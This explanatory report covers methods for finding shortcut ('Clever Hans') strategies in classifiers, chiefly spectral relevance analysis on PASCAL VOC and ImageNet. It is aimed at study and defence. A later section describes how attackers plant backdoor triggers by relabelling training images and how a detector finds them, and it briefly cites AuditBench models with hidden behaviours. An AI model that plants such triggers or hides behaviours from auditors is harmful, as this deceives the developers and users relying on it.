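# Finding unexpected model strategies by searching whole datasets

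## What is being searched for, and how a search works

A machine-learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from examples. Its developers choose the examples and the training procedure, but they don't specify how the trained model should get from an input to an output, and usually nobody knows how it does. A classifier that has learned to label photographs of horses may rely on the shape of the animal, but it may also rely on the fences of a riding arena or a mark in the corner of the picture that no one had noticed. Since about 2019, researchers have been building methods that search a whole dataset at once to find out what a model relies on. The model under investigation is the *subject model*, and a *strategy* is a basis for its outputs that a group of inputs share.

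The strategies that cause the most worry are named after Clever Hans, a horse shown in Berlin in the early 1900s that answered sums and other questions by tapping a hoof, and was usually right. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst reported in *Clever Hans* that the horse tapped until the questioner unintentionally gave a slight upward jerk of the head, so it read numerals correctly in 98% of trials when the questioner knew the answer and in 8% when nobody present did.

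A model uses a *Clever Hans strategy* when it gets right answers by relying on a cue that merely happens to accompany them in the data. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen et al., 2019) reports several such strategies in image classifiers, including recognising horses by a copyright tag.

### Why a good test score does not settle the matter

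Developers normally judge a model by its score on a test set, a batch of inputs kept out of training. They usually create the test set by splitting a single collection at random. Any cue that accompanies the right answer in the training part then accompanies it in the test part too, so a model that has learned only the cue will score well. Hans's exhibitions had the same defect, because the person asking the question knew the answer.

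Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a simple network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. At least three rules fit these pictures: classify by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by position. All three rules give the same answers on new pictures with the same layout, so accuracy on those pictures can't show which rule the network learned. It had learned position, and when the researchers put the shapes in other places, it did no better than guessing.

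A larger test set from the same source does not help, because it only measures the same uninformative score more precisely. Careful model selection does not help either, because the validation data that developers use to choose between candidate models often contain the cue as well (Delzer and Bender, 2026, *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*).

A cue that always works in the training data is good enough only if the model is never used on data from elsewhere. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia detector that did well on X-rays from the hospitals in its training data but surprisingly badly on X-rays from other hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because some hospitals had higher rates of it.

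### Checking a suspicion, and searching without one

Once somebody suspects the metal token, they can test the suspicion fairly easily by covering the token and seeing whether the prediction changes. Concept activation vectors are a subtler test. The researcher collects pictures that contain some concept, say stripes, and pictures that do not, works out how the model's internal numbers differ between the two sets, and measures how much a small push in the direction of that difference changes the output. But the researcher has to think of the concept before testing for it. Comparing scores across labelled subgroups has the same limitation. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, note that collecting the right labels requires a developer to anticipate every relevant kind of error.

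In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested how much detecting a problem depends on already suspecting it. They asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Some participants saw one of three kinds of explanation of the model's predictions, and others saw only the predictions. The researchers warned one group that the model might rely on an irrelevant signal and told the other group nothing. Without the warning, none of the explanations helped people detect the problem. With it, only the concept test helped, and only when the signal was visible.

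This is evidence against finding unknown strategies by browsing through explanations. It is less clearly evidence against searching, because the participants did not have the explanations of a whole dataset sorted for them. Delzer and Bender explain why the sorting might matter. Not every input contains the cue, so a model with a Clever Hans strategy will often produce explanations that look sensible. Suppose the cue occurs in 2% of images. Someone who inspects 50 images at random then has a better than one-in-three chance of never seeing it, and anyone who sees it once may well dismiss it as an oddity, which is harder to do when forty such cases are grouped together.

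### The five steps

A classroom example introduces most of the vocabulary. A pupil has answered 300 word problems, nearly all correctly, and the teacher wants to know how. The teacher could ask the pupil to shade the words that led to each answer. The shading corresponds to an *attribution map*, a set of scores for how much each part of one input contributed to one output. Researchers draw the scores for an image as a heatmap. The teacher could instead collect the pupil's rough work, which corresponds to *activations*, the numbers a model computes internally while processing an input.

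Three hundred shaded pages are hard to compare, so the teacher turns each into a short list of numbers that record how much shading fell on the figures, the verbs, and the word "altogether". Such a list is an *embedding* if similar inputs get similar lists. (Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, most of which have no such clear meaning.) *Clustering* is sorting items into groups by similarity, without labels given in advance. When the teacher clusters the pages, one group contains forty problems in which the pupil shaded only "altogether" and then added up all the numbers in the problem.

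The searches that researchers run on models mostly go the same way:

1. Represent each input by a record of what the model did with it.
2. Group the representations.
3. Rank the groups, so that the most suspicious come first.
4. Name each group by saying what its members have in common.
5. Test the name on new data, preferably data in which the cue and the right answer come apart.

For the pupil, the last step is a problem that contains "altogether" and calls for subtraction.

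*Cluster Paths* (2025) is a simple example of representing and grouping. The experimenters trained a small network to tell cats from dogs on pictures with an added patch whose colour indicated the animal, and the network scored around 95% on its normal test set. They then clustered the activations of 10,000 pictures at each of four layers and followed each picture from cluster to cluster. The paths split almost entirely by patch colour.

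The ranking rule depends on the purpose of the search. Lapuschkin and colleagues look for groups that stand well apart from the rest. Plumb and colleagues look for errors, so they multiply a group's error rate by its number of errors. A group of 50 images with 20 errors (0.4 × 20 = 8) ranks above a group of 4 images with 4 errors (1 × 4 = 4).

Once a group of errors has been given a name, the name should be tested on new data. One reason is that a search for errors returns only errors. Plumb and colleagues imagine a classifier that is right on 90% of pictures of zebras with people. A method that returns only the other 10% will leave its user believing that the classifier always fails on such pictures. Testing the classifier on new pictures of zebras with people would correct this.

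The other reason is that a model may not use a pattern that exists in the data. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) studied classifiers that read two sentences and decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In the standard training collection for this task, the odds of "contradiction" are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" is present. To find out whether a model trained on the collection uses the word, researchers can edit it out, keep the meaning, and check whether the prediction changes. *UNMASK* ran this kind of test on ten patterns that had passed its statistical checks. A network called BERT relied on nine of them, while RoBERTa, a closely related network trained on the same data, relied on only six.

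Lapuschkin and colleagues called their method "semi-automated", which also describes most of its successors. The computer produces the records, groups them and ranks the groups. A person looks at the few groups near the top, says what they share, and designs the follow-up test. More of the person's work is now being automated. In UNMASK, a language model first proposes the patterns, each as a line of code that returns true or false for any text, so naming comes before grouping. Programs merge duplicate patterns and check the remaining ones on held-out data, and language models write and vet the edits.

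People are still needed, mainly to judge whether a pattern the search finds is a problem. For example, some dermatologists draw on the skin beside a suspicious mole, and skin-cancer classifiers have used the ink in their predictions. A program can group the inked photographs, but a person has to know how the ink got there to recognize the problem. Adebayo and colleagues likewise say that it is ultimately up to domain experts to decide whether a signal is spurious.

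### What goes into the groups

Researchers have grouped three kinds of thing, and the choice largely fixes what a search can turn up.

Explanations, usually attribution maps, show a person where to look. If forty heatmaps highlight the same corner, that corner can be checked even when all forty predictions are correct. But a heatmap shows only location, and Delzer and Bender observe that cues which overlap in the image, such as a background texture and a colour cast, are hard to tell apart on a map. The maps themselves may also be unreliable. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, warn that different attribution methods can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction.

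Activations can separate cues that overlap in the image, since the deeper layers of a network often encode them separately. However, a cluster of activations doesn't include a picture of the cue, so a person has to guess the cue from the cluster's members. Activations can also contain information that doesn't affect the output, so there is more reason to run a follow-up test here.

Errors are the most direct target. A *slice* is a set of inputs sharing a describable property on which the model does worse than average (Plumb and colleagues say "blindspot"), and *slice discovery* means finding slices automatically, without labels for the property that defines them. It requires the right answer for every input. It also needs errors to group, so it can't find a Clever Hans strategy that works on every input in the dataset. A slice shows where a model fails but doesn't by itself explain why. *Discovery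 and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) points out that the failures in one slice may come from a single misleading cue, from several, or from the absence of evidence the model needed.

Another approach uses no fixed dataset. An *interpretability agent* is a language model with tools that forms and tests hypotheses about a subject model. It writes inputs, observes the outputs, revises its hypothesis and tries again. Pfungst worked similarly when he put blinders on Hans and found that correct answers fell from 89% to 6% with the questioner out of sight. An agent can try inputs that no dataset contains, but it covers only what it thinks of trying, so the search again depends partly on imagination, now the agent's rather than the developer's.

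Agents also make it easy to mistake an anecdote for a finding. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a striking example from a pattern, which it defines as a claim that predicts outputs from inputs. One strange summary of a novel is an example, while the claim that the model's summaries of famous novels exceed 100 words more than a fifth of the time is a pattern, and anyone can check it by asking for more summaries.

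### Recall, false alarms and planted flaws

A good search method finds most of the flaws that are there, and most of what it reports is real. Its recall, which this report calls the *discovery rate*, is the share of known flaws that it finds. The usual measure of false findings is the *false discovery rate*, the share of reported findings that match no real flaw. Suppose a model has four known flaws and a method reports ten findings, six of which match three of the flaws. The discovery rate is then 75% and the false discovery rate is 40%.

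The first calculation cannot be done for an ordinary model, because nobody knows how many flaws it has. Brute force could not establish the number either. If an image is described by just 20 yes-or-no properties, each of which can be required, excluded or ignored, there are about 3.5 billion groups to check, and the property that matters may not be among the 20. Madras and colleagues, working with language and image-generating models, also conclude that the true effects usually cannot be enumerated.

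False alarms are easier to deal with, at least when a finding is a definite claim that someone can retest. Madras and colleagues retested the output of several searches in which language models looked for patterns using rules of thumb, and found false discovery rates between 0.4 and 0.95. They then had the same methods use half their queries to search and half to retest, and kept only the patterns with strong enough evidence. This lowered the false discovery rate to about 0.1, which was their target. The number of true discoveries also fell, by 36% on average, so a method with few false alarms may simply be reporting very little.

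To measure recall, researchers build a strategy, error or behaviour into a model, called a *planted flaw*, so that they know what a search should find. Adebayo and colleagues pasted a hospital tag onto the hand X-rays of all the children below puberty in a training set, and trained a model to estimate age from the images. To check that the model had learned to rely on the tag, they added it to other X-rays and counted how often the prediction switched to the youngest group. They counted a model as relying on a signal such as the tag only if its prediction switched more than 85% of the time, and used models that switched less than 10% of the time as healthy controls. With these controls, they found that attribution maps sometimes suggested that a model depended on a signal it ignored.

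Plumb and colleagues planted errors by mislabelling chosen kinds of training image, such as every picture with both a square and a circle. *AuditBench* (2026) is a set of 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Agents with various tools try to identify each model's behaviour.

A planted flaw may be easier or harder to find than one that arises by itself. *AuditBench* gives some support for this concern, because how well a given auditing tool worked varied dramatically with how the experimenters had trained the model. A discovery rate therefore depends on both the method and how the flaws were planted, and how far it carries over to flaws that nobody planted is an open question.

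## Spectral relevance analysis of a small image dataset

Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) in 2019. The method clusters attribution maps and was, as far as they knew, the first largely automatic way to examine a classifier's strategies across a whole dataset. They tried it on PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs of objects from 20 classes, such as horses, boats and aeroplanes. Researchers had used this benchmark for years without noticing the copyright tags on some of its horse pictures.

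The team studied two models. The first was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design without a deep network. It describes many small patches of a photograph by their edges, compares them with 256 typical patches, and summarises the differences in a long list of numbers. It makes one such list for the whole picture and one for each of seven regions, so it can learn that something matters in a particular part of the picture. A weighted sum of all these numbers gives the score for a class. The second model was a neural network trained first on ImageNet, a much larger photo collection, and then on PASCAL VOC.

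The two models did about equally well on horses. Average precision, which is high when a model ranks pictures with a horse above pictures without one, was 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier and 81.6% for the network. These scores give no sign that the models recognise horses in different ways.

### Tracing a score back to the pixels

The maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach, Binder and colleagues introduced in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2015). (Sebastian Bach later published as Sebastian Lapuschkin.) A neural network computes its output layer by layer, starting from the pixels. LRP works backward from the output score, dividing it among the neurons of the layer below, then dividing each neuron's share among the neurons below it, and so on down to the pixels. Each neuron's or pixel's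 share is its relevance.

The conservation rule requires that no relevance appears or disappears on the way, so the relevances *R* of all the pixels *p* sum to the output for the image *x*:

Σₚ Rₚ = f(x)

The redistribution rule determines who gets what. Each neuron *j* passes its relevance to its inputs in proportion to what they contributed to its activation. If zᵢⱼ is the contribution of input *i* to neuron *j*, usually the input's own activation times the weight of the connection, then input *i* collects

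Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) × Rⱼ

Suppose a toy network has two inputs, the part of a photograph that shows the horse and the corner with the tag. Neuron A receives 1 from the horse and 3 from the corner, and neuron B receives 3 from the horse and 1 from the corner. Both have an activation of 4. The output adds all of A's activation to half of B's, so the horse score is 4 + 2 = 6. LRP gives A a relevance of 4 and B a relevance of 2. A passes 1 to the horse and 3 to the corner, and B passes 1.5 to the horse and 0.5 to the corner. The horse ends up with 2.5 and the corner with 3.5, which again sum to 6, so more than half of the horse score came from the tag.

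Bach and colleagues pointed out that conservation alone doesn't make a map meaningful. Suppose one input contributes 3 to a score and another contributes −1, for a total of 2. A rule that split the score by the absolute size of each contribution would assign them 1.5 and 0.5. These also sum to 2, but the second input now looks like evidence for the class when it was evidence against it. Proportional redistribution correctly assigns 3 and −1.

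The proportional rule can produce very large shares when a neuron's inputs nearly cancel. If they contribute 3 and −2.9, their sum is 0.1, and a relevance of 1 turns into shares of 30 and −29. For the Fisher vector classifier, the researchers therefore added a stabilising constant to the denominator. Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015), in *Analyzing Classifiers*, acknowledge that the constant absorbs or creates some relevance, so the total is no longer exactly conserved, but they found that it gave the best maps. For the neural network, the 2019 team handled positive and negative contributions separately. They divided twice the neuron's relevance among the positive inputs and subtracted the neuron's relevance once across the negative ones, so the total stayed the same.

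A more serious doubt about the maps comes from *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019), which tested LRP and seven similar methods on neural networks. For LRP and all but one of the others, the explanations did not depend on the parameters of the later layers, which turn what the network has detected into a decision between classes. A map that does not depend on those layers may show which parts of a picture the early layers respond to, without showing what made the network classify it as an aeroplane. This is a good reason to treat a group of similar maps as a lead and to test it by changing the images.

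Researchers still use LRP to find such leads. *From Clever Hans to Hypotheses* (2026) applies it to transformer networks that interpret EEG recordings, which measure electrical activity at the scalp. On one task, telling left from right, the maps showed that the successful models used a Clever Hans strategy. The same electrodes stood out across training runs, but the sign of their relevance sometimes flipped.

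### From maps to groups

SpRAy begins with one map for each image in a class. The maps differ in size, so the method divides each one into a 20 × 20 grid and adds up the relevance in each cell, which turns the map into a list of 400 numbers. Lapuschkin and colleagues got qualitatively the same results with grids from 5 × 5 to 50 × 50, so the choice of 20 doesn't seem to matter much.

SpRAy next builds a similarity graph, in which each map is a point and lines join similar maps. It finds each map's *k* nearest neighbours, where *k* is the logarithm of the number of maps, or about 5 for a class with 200 images. Two maps have a similarity of 1 if either is among the other's nearest neighbours, and 0 otherwise.

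Suppose a smaller graph connects four heatmaps by graded similarities. Maps 1 and 2 are centred on the horse, and maps 3 and 4 on the corner. The similarity is 1 within each pair and 0.1 between maps from different pairs, and a map's similarity to itself is set to 0. The *degree* of a map is the sum of its similarities to the others, which is 1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.2 for all four.

SpRAy puts these numbers into a matrix called the normalised Laplacian, which has 1s on its diagonal. Every other entry is minus the similarity of two maps, divided by the square root of the product of their degrees. In the example, that is −1/1.2 = −0.83 within a pair and −0.1/1.2 = −0.08 across pairs. The matrix has four eigenvalues, as many as there are maps.

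Each eigenvalue of this matrix corresponds to a way of assigning one number to every map, and it measures how much the numbers differ between similar maps. The calculation multiplies the similarity of each pair of maps by the squared difference between their numbers, then adds up the results. This sum is high when similar maps have very different numbers. Dividing it by the sum of the squared numbers, each multiplied by the degree of its map, makes assignments comparable. The smallest eigenvalue is the lowest value this ratio can take, and each later one is the lowest value for an assignment independent of those that gave the earlier eigenvalues.

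| Numbers for maps 1, 2, 3, 4 | Cost | Divide by | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 4.8 | 0 |
| 1, 1, −1, −1 | 4 × 0.1 × 2² = 1.6 | 4.8 | 0.33 |
| 1, −1, 0, 0 | 1 × 2² + 4 × 0.1 × 1² = 4.4 | 2.4 | 1.83 |
| 0, 0, 1, −1 | 1 × 2² + 4 × 0.1 × 1² = 4.4 | 2.4 | 1.83 |

Giving all the maps the same number incurs no penalty, so the smallest eigenvalue is always 0. Separating the horse maps from the corner maps incurs a small penalty, because it cuts only weak links. Any further separation has to split a pair, which incurs a large penalty. The eigenvalues rise by 0.33, then by 1.5, then not at all. The largest jump, or *eigengap*, comes after the second eigenvalue and indicates two groups.

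If the similarity across pairs were 0, the graph would split into two separate pieces and the eigenvalues would be 0, 0, 2 and 2. *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* (von Luxburg, 2007), which the SpRAy team followed, proves that the number of zero eigenvalues always equals the number of separate pieces. If the similarity across pairs were 0.5, the eigenvalues would be 0, 1, 1.5 and 1.5. The largest jump would come after the first eigenvalue, so the four maps would count as one group.

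The pieces are rarely separate in real maps, and the eigengap is only a rule of thumb. According to von Luxburg, it works well when the groups are distinct but is ambiguous when they overlap. The result can also be quite sensitive to how the graph is built, and there is little theory to guide that choice. The SpRAy team used the tutorial's recommended settings and reported that replacing the 1s with distances changed little.

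Once the number of groups is chosen, a standard clustering procedure sorts the maps into them, using the same assignments of numbers that produced the eigenvalues. In the example, the second row of the table already separates the two pairs. A program can also draw the maps as points on a plane, with similar maps close together. A person then inspects the groups.

### Four groups of horse pictures

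For the Fisher vector classifier's maps of horse pictures, there were clear jumps after the third and the fourth eigenvalue. Lapuschkin and colleagues settled on four groups and described each as a strategy:

- detecting a horse and rider
- detecting a source tag in portrait-format pictures
- detecting wooden hurdles and other surroundings of horse riding
- detecting a source tag in landscape-format pictures.

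The source tag is the copyright notice of an online archive of horse photographs. It appears on about a fifth of the horse images, in both the training and test sets.

The tag accounts for two of the four groups, probably because fitting tall and wide pictures to the same square grid changes the tag's position and shape on the map. Heatmaps show only location, so a single strategy can appear as several groups, and someone has to notice that they belong together.

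The researchers then edited the images to test whether the tag mattered. When they removed it from a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the neural network's output hardly changed. They also pasted the tag into a picture of a sports car on a green meadow. The classifier had correctly not labelled the original picture as a horse, but it did so once the tag was added. Across the class, the classifier also detected a considerably larger share of the horses in tagged pictures than in untagged ones, and the network did not. This is strong evidence that the classifier relied on the tag, since both removing and adding it changed the result.

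The evidence about hurdles is weaker, but it shows what the maps add to a comparison of scores. Both models detected horses better in pictures with hurdles, so the scores alone suggest that both relied on the hurdles. But a horse photographed from the front in mid-jump also looks unusually tall and narrow. The network's maps highlighted the horse and the rider's knees but not the hurdle, whereas the Fisher vector classifier's maps highlighted the hurdle. So the network probably did better on these pictures because of the horse's pose.

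### Why SpRAy clusters maps and not photographs

For comparison, the team also clustered the photographs themselves, which is simpler than clustering their relevance maps. The horse photographs formed one continuous cloud, arranged by the composition and colours of the scene. The tag covers only a few pixels, so sharing it doesn't make two photographs more alike, but it does make their maps very similar if the classifier puts most of the relevance on the tag.

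A more basic reason is that the photographs are the same whichever model classifies them, so grouping them can't reveal how two models differ. Grouping the maps instead put the same horse pictures into distinct groups for the Fisher vector classifier and into a single group for the neural network, which did not use the tag.

The aeroplane pictures are less obvious, because the photographs do form groups. One group shows planes in a clear blue sky, and the rest mostly show planes on the ground at airports. Some of the planes in blue sky also form a separate group in the neural network's maps, but the photographs alone could not have revealed why.

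### What the team already knew, and what it discovered

The team found the horse tag by hand more than three years before SpRAy, although Fraunhofer HHI, where two of the authors worked, says on its web page *Spectral Relevance Analysis* that the team found it using SpRAy. *Analyzing Classifiers*, from December 2015, already contains heatmaps with nearly all the relevance in the tagged corner, an average heatmap for the class with the same hot spot, and the test of removing the tag. It also reports that the Fisher vector classifier recognised boats largely by the water beneath them.

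The horse result shows that SpRAy can recover a strategy its developers already knew about. This is a useful check, but it was not blind, because they knew what a good answer would look like.

SpRAy revealed a pattern in the aeroplane class that Lapuschkin and colleagues had missed when they inspected heatmaps from all 20 classes by hand. The neural network accepts only square inputs, so the team had shrunk each photograph to 256 pixels on its longer side and filled the missing strips by copying the pixels at the edge. For a wide photograph of a plane in flight, this adds smooth blue bands at the top and bottom. SpRAy found large gaps between several of the smallest eigenvalues for the network's aeroplane heatmaps, and one small group of these heatmaps had strong relevance along the top and bottom borders.

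Looking through the original photographs would not have helped either, because the bands exist only in the versions that the network receives. The averaging that had exposed the tag may also work less well here, because the tag drew nearly all the relevance to one corner, while the border effect stood out in only a small group of maps.

To check the finding, the team prepared the aeroplane pictures in five other ways. They mirrored the edge of the picture outwards, cropped the picture to a square, or filled the strips with sky blue, a random plain colour or random noise. Each method lowered the network's aeroplane score on average, with noise lowering it most and sky blue least.

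The drop with noise is not conclusive, because bands of noise are unlike anything in the training data and might have disturbed the network in other ways. The test on pictures without aeroplanes is more convincing, because plain bands of a suitable colour raised the aeroplane score, and an unfamiliar input would not obviously do that. Bands at the top and bottom (needed by about 3,800 of these pictures) raised the score more than bands at the sides (needed by about 900). This matches the maps, in which the side borders were only weakly relevant.

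The network used the image border as an additional cue for aeroplanes, not as its main one. When noise replaced the copied pixels, the relevance in the middle of the picture stayed almost the same, and by the researchers' own measure the network relied little on the background for this class. The researchers expected that the border cue could cause false alarms if someone pointed a camera at an empty sky.

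### Networks that play Atari games

The 2019 paper is also known for its findings about neural networks that had learned to play Atari games, but the most striking of these came from reading individual heatmaps. In *Video Pinball*, the heatmaps never showed relevance on the flippers. When the researchers watched the network play, they saw that it controlled the ball entirely by nudging the virtual table, just gently enough to avoid the tilt penalty. It steered the ball past one target four times to earn an extra ball, then bounced it through another to score indefinitely.

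In *Breakout*, the player uses a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. The network learned to dig a tunnel through the side of the wall so that the ball would bounce around above the wall and break the most valuable bricks. Earlier researchers had observed this strategy, and Lapuschkin and colleagues traced how it developed. They saved the network at 200 points in its training and measured how much relevance fell on the ball, the paddle and the tunnel. The ball became important first, then the paddle, and the tunnel after roughly 40 rounds of training. This measurement doesn't require clustering, but researchers must choose the objects beforehand.

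The team then applied SpRAy to about 95 seconds of each game. In *Breakout*, it separated the early phase, when the wall was mostly intact, from the late phase, when the ball was above the wall. In *Video Pinball*, it found three main groups, which also largely followed the course of the game. Clustering the raw video frames produced many small groups of moments close together in time, so the relevance maps gave a clearer picture. But the researchers had already identified these phases by eye, and the clustering found no new strategy.

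Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, tested the idea that a *Breakout* network aims at tunnels. The tunnel stood out in their maps too, but when they mirrored the wall so that the tunnel was on the other side, the pattern of relevance did not follow it. This shows that a bright tunnel on a heatmap is not enough to establish that a network is aiming at it. It doesn't refute the LRP result, because they used a different network and three other kinds of map. They also collected 46 claims about game-playing networks from papers that used heatmaps as evidence, and only three of the claims came with more direct experimental support. The evidence for the horse tag and the aeroplane border is stronger than for the tunnel, because in those cases the researchers changed the images and measured what happened.

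### No measure of recall or false alarms

Lapuschkin and colleagues did not measure SpRAy's recall or false alarms. They planted no flaws for it to find, and they did not count how many of the groups they examined, across 20 classes and two models, were harmless. Their evidence that SpRAy works is a few recovered strategies and one discovery.

Their results do include a hint of what the method can miss. For aeroplanes, the Fisher vector classifier relied heavily on plain background in the upper part of the picture. The researchers noticed this on the plot of the maps, but it was much less apparent from the eigenvalues. An eigengap appears when some maps differ sharply from the rest. If a model uses the same bad cue for nearly every image of a class, the maps may form a single group in which nothing looks unusual. Unlike methods that cluster errors, SpRAy doesn't need the model to make mistakes,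 but it does need the model to use different cues for different images of a class.

Researchers have continued to use the method, including in medicine. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025) applies much the same steps to classifiers of brain scans, and clusters the scans as well as the heatmaps. In 2026, Delzer and Bender trained image classifiers on small datasets in which a false cue almost always accompanied the right answer, then used SpRAy to sort the images by whether the cue was present. Several methods for correcting a Clever Hans strategy need images labelled in this way. SpRAy worked poorly when the cue was visually complex, or when very few images were exceptions to the link between cue and answer. Even so, Delzer and Bender knew of no broadly suitable alternative except labelling the images by hand.

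## Spectral relevance analysis on ImageNet

The horse tag and the aeroplane border turned up in a dataset with 20 classes, few enough for a person to plot the eigenvalues of each class and look for jumps. ImageNet has 1,000 classes and more than a million photographs. Developers often train a network on ImageNet before adapting it to another task, so a bad cue learned there can carry over to many later models. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2020; first released in 2019) adapted SpRAy to a dataset of this size.

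Reading eigenvalues by hand fails on ImageNet mainly because there are 1,000 plots. The plots also provide no common number for comparing classes, and someone with time to inspect only 20 classes needs a way to choose them.

### One score for each class

SpRAy's clustering step already gives every map a position. In the earlier example with four maps, the numbers 1, 1, −1, −1 put the two horse maps at one end of a line and the two corner maps at the other. Anders and colleagues measure how cleanly the groups separate in these positions. For a single coordinate, the calculation compares two kinds of scatter:

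between groups: B = Σₖ (μₖ − μ)²

within groups: W = Σₖ Σᵢ (xᵢ − μₖ)²

Here xᵢ is the position of a map in group *k*, μₖ is the mean position of that group, and μ is the mean position of all the maps. The separability of the grouping is B/W.

Suppose the six maps of one class lie at 0, 1, 2, 10, 11 and 12, and clustering divides them into the lower three and the upper three. The group means are 1 and 11 and the overall mean is 6, so B is 25 + 25 = 50. W is 2 + 2 = 4, and the separability is 12.5. If the maps of another class are spread evenly at 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, the same division gives B = 18 and W = 16, for a separability of about 1.1, so the first class should be inspected before the second.

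Real maps have several coordinates, so Fisher discriminant analysis, a standard technique, finds the directions along which the groups separate best. The score for the class is the average separability over several clusterings (into 2 to 32 groups in one experiment), so nobody has to choose the right number of groups beforehand.

A tight group far from everything else raises the score sharply, and near-duplicates form such a group. The laptop class stood out in the ImageNet ranking because many of its pictures are nearly identical. They show a digitally rendered laptop lid from the same angle on a white background, each with a different printed pattern.

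### A test with coloured digits

To check the score against known answers, Anders and colleagues used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in white on black. They made ten versions of it, colouring 20% of the images of one digit in each, for example making some of the zeros blue, and trained a separate network on each version. In that example, a network that has learned the colour cue should call any blue digit a zero, so they coloured every validation image and measured how far accuracy fell from its normal 98–99%.

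They then divided the maps of the partly coloured class into two groups and computed the separability score, which was high for the digits 0, 1, 3, 6, 7 and 9. All of these networks except the one for digit 1 had clearly learned the colour, since their accuracy on coloured images was below 30%. Colour confused the network for digit 1 comparatively little, despite its high score. The opposite error occurred with digit 8, where the score was close to zero although the network often misclassified coloured digits as eights.

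The networks for 2 and 4 made little or no use of the colour, and their maps did not separate well. This is reassuring because it suggests that a colour difference between images isn't enough to split the maps when the network barely uses colour. Delzer and Bender also found two distinct clusters in a coloured version of MNIST, one for digits that the model classified by colour and one for digits that it classified by shape.

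So the score revealed most of the colour cues that the networks had learned. But the test was easy, because the researchers knew there should be two groups and asked for two. Every class they scored also contained a planted cue, so the results don't show how often the score would be high for a class without one.

### Ranking the classes of ImageNet

For ImageNet, Anders and colleagues studied VGG-16, a widely used image classifier. They scored all 1,000 classes and inspected 103: the 20 highest-scoring, the 20 lowest-scoring, and 63 picked at random. They judged whether each inspected class contained a likely Clever Hans cue, then checked how well the score predicted their judgements.

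They measured this with the area under the curve (AUC), which here is the probability that a class with a suspected cue scores higher than a class without one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUC was high among the 20 top classes and essentially at chance among both the 20 bottom classes and the random ones. Some of the bottom classes contained suspected cues. The researchers concluded that a high score is an excellent indicator of Clever Hans behaviour, but a low score doesn't rule it out.

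The second half of this conclusion is safer than the first. The researchers attributed the poor results outside the top 20 to how rare cues were there. Rarity makes an AUC noisy, but it would not by itself pull the AUC down to 0.5, so the score may carry little information about ordinary classes. An AUC within the top 20 measures only how well the score orders those 20 classes. Someone planning an inspection would most want to know the share of them that had a cue, which the AUC does not give.

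Anders and colleagues acknowledge that their "ground truth" was also subjective. They based it on the description of each class in ImageNet's taxonomy and on their own understanding of the pictures, so another team might have judged some cases differently. A suspicious pattern in the pictures doesn't prove that the network uses it.

Still, the clusters were informative. The pictures in one "garbage truck" cluster shared a watermark in the bottom left corner, and the heatmaps highlighted it. In the class "stole" (a kind of shawl), one cluster showed stoles on mannequins, with high relevance on the mannequins' heads. The class "carton" had two watermarks, one in Chinese characters across the middle of the picture and one in Latin letters at the bottom right.

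The researchers tested several of these cues by adding them to every image in a validation set of 100 classes. The Chinese characters and the pattern of cut lines from the "jigsaw puzzle" class lowered accuracy considerably. The garbage-truck watermark hardly changed accuracy, even though it had stood out on the heatmaps. It may raise the network's garbage-truck score, but not enough to make the network classify a picture of something else as a garbage truck. The clusters alone could not have shown which cues would lower accuracy considerably.

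### Why backdoors are easier to find

Clustering heatmaps takes a lot of computation because every image needs its own explanation. Security researchers already had a simpler way to find suspicious training images, using the model's activations. They designed it to detect *backdoors*. An attacker creates a backdoor by adding a trigger to some training images and changing their labels, so that the trained model gives the attacker's chosen answer whenever the trigger appears.

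Anders and colleagues tested whether this method also finds Clever Hans cues. They made two versions of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs from ten classes, using the same 3 × 3 grey patch. For the Clever Hans version, they added the patch to 25% of the aeroplane pictures. For the backdoor version, they added it to 10% of all pictures and relabelled them as aeroplanes. They then trained a small network on each version.

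The detector, called Spectral Signatures, finds the direction in which the activations of all the pictures labelled as aeroplanes vary most. It then scores each picture by its squared distance from the average along that direction. This separated the backdoored pictures from the others perfectly, with an AUC of 1.0. For the Clever Hans pictures, the AUC was only slightly above 0.5.

This is probably because a backdoored picture shows a frog or a ship, and only the patch supports the label "aeroplane". The network has to respond strongly to the patch, and the rest of the picture doesn't resemble an aeroplane. A Clever Hans picture shows a real aeroplane with a patch in the corner. The network could classify it correctly without the patch, and its activations look much like those for any other aeroplane.

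This is a useful warning that a method can find every planted backdoor and still be useless for finding cues that occur naturally. However, the experiment doesn't establish that SpRAy would have done better, because the researchers did not run it on these two datasets. The networks also classified only 49.1% and 46.6% of clean images correctly. If the first network had barely learned the patch, as some of the MNIST networks barely learned the colour, there would have been little for any method to find.

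### Swimming trunks

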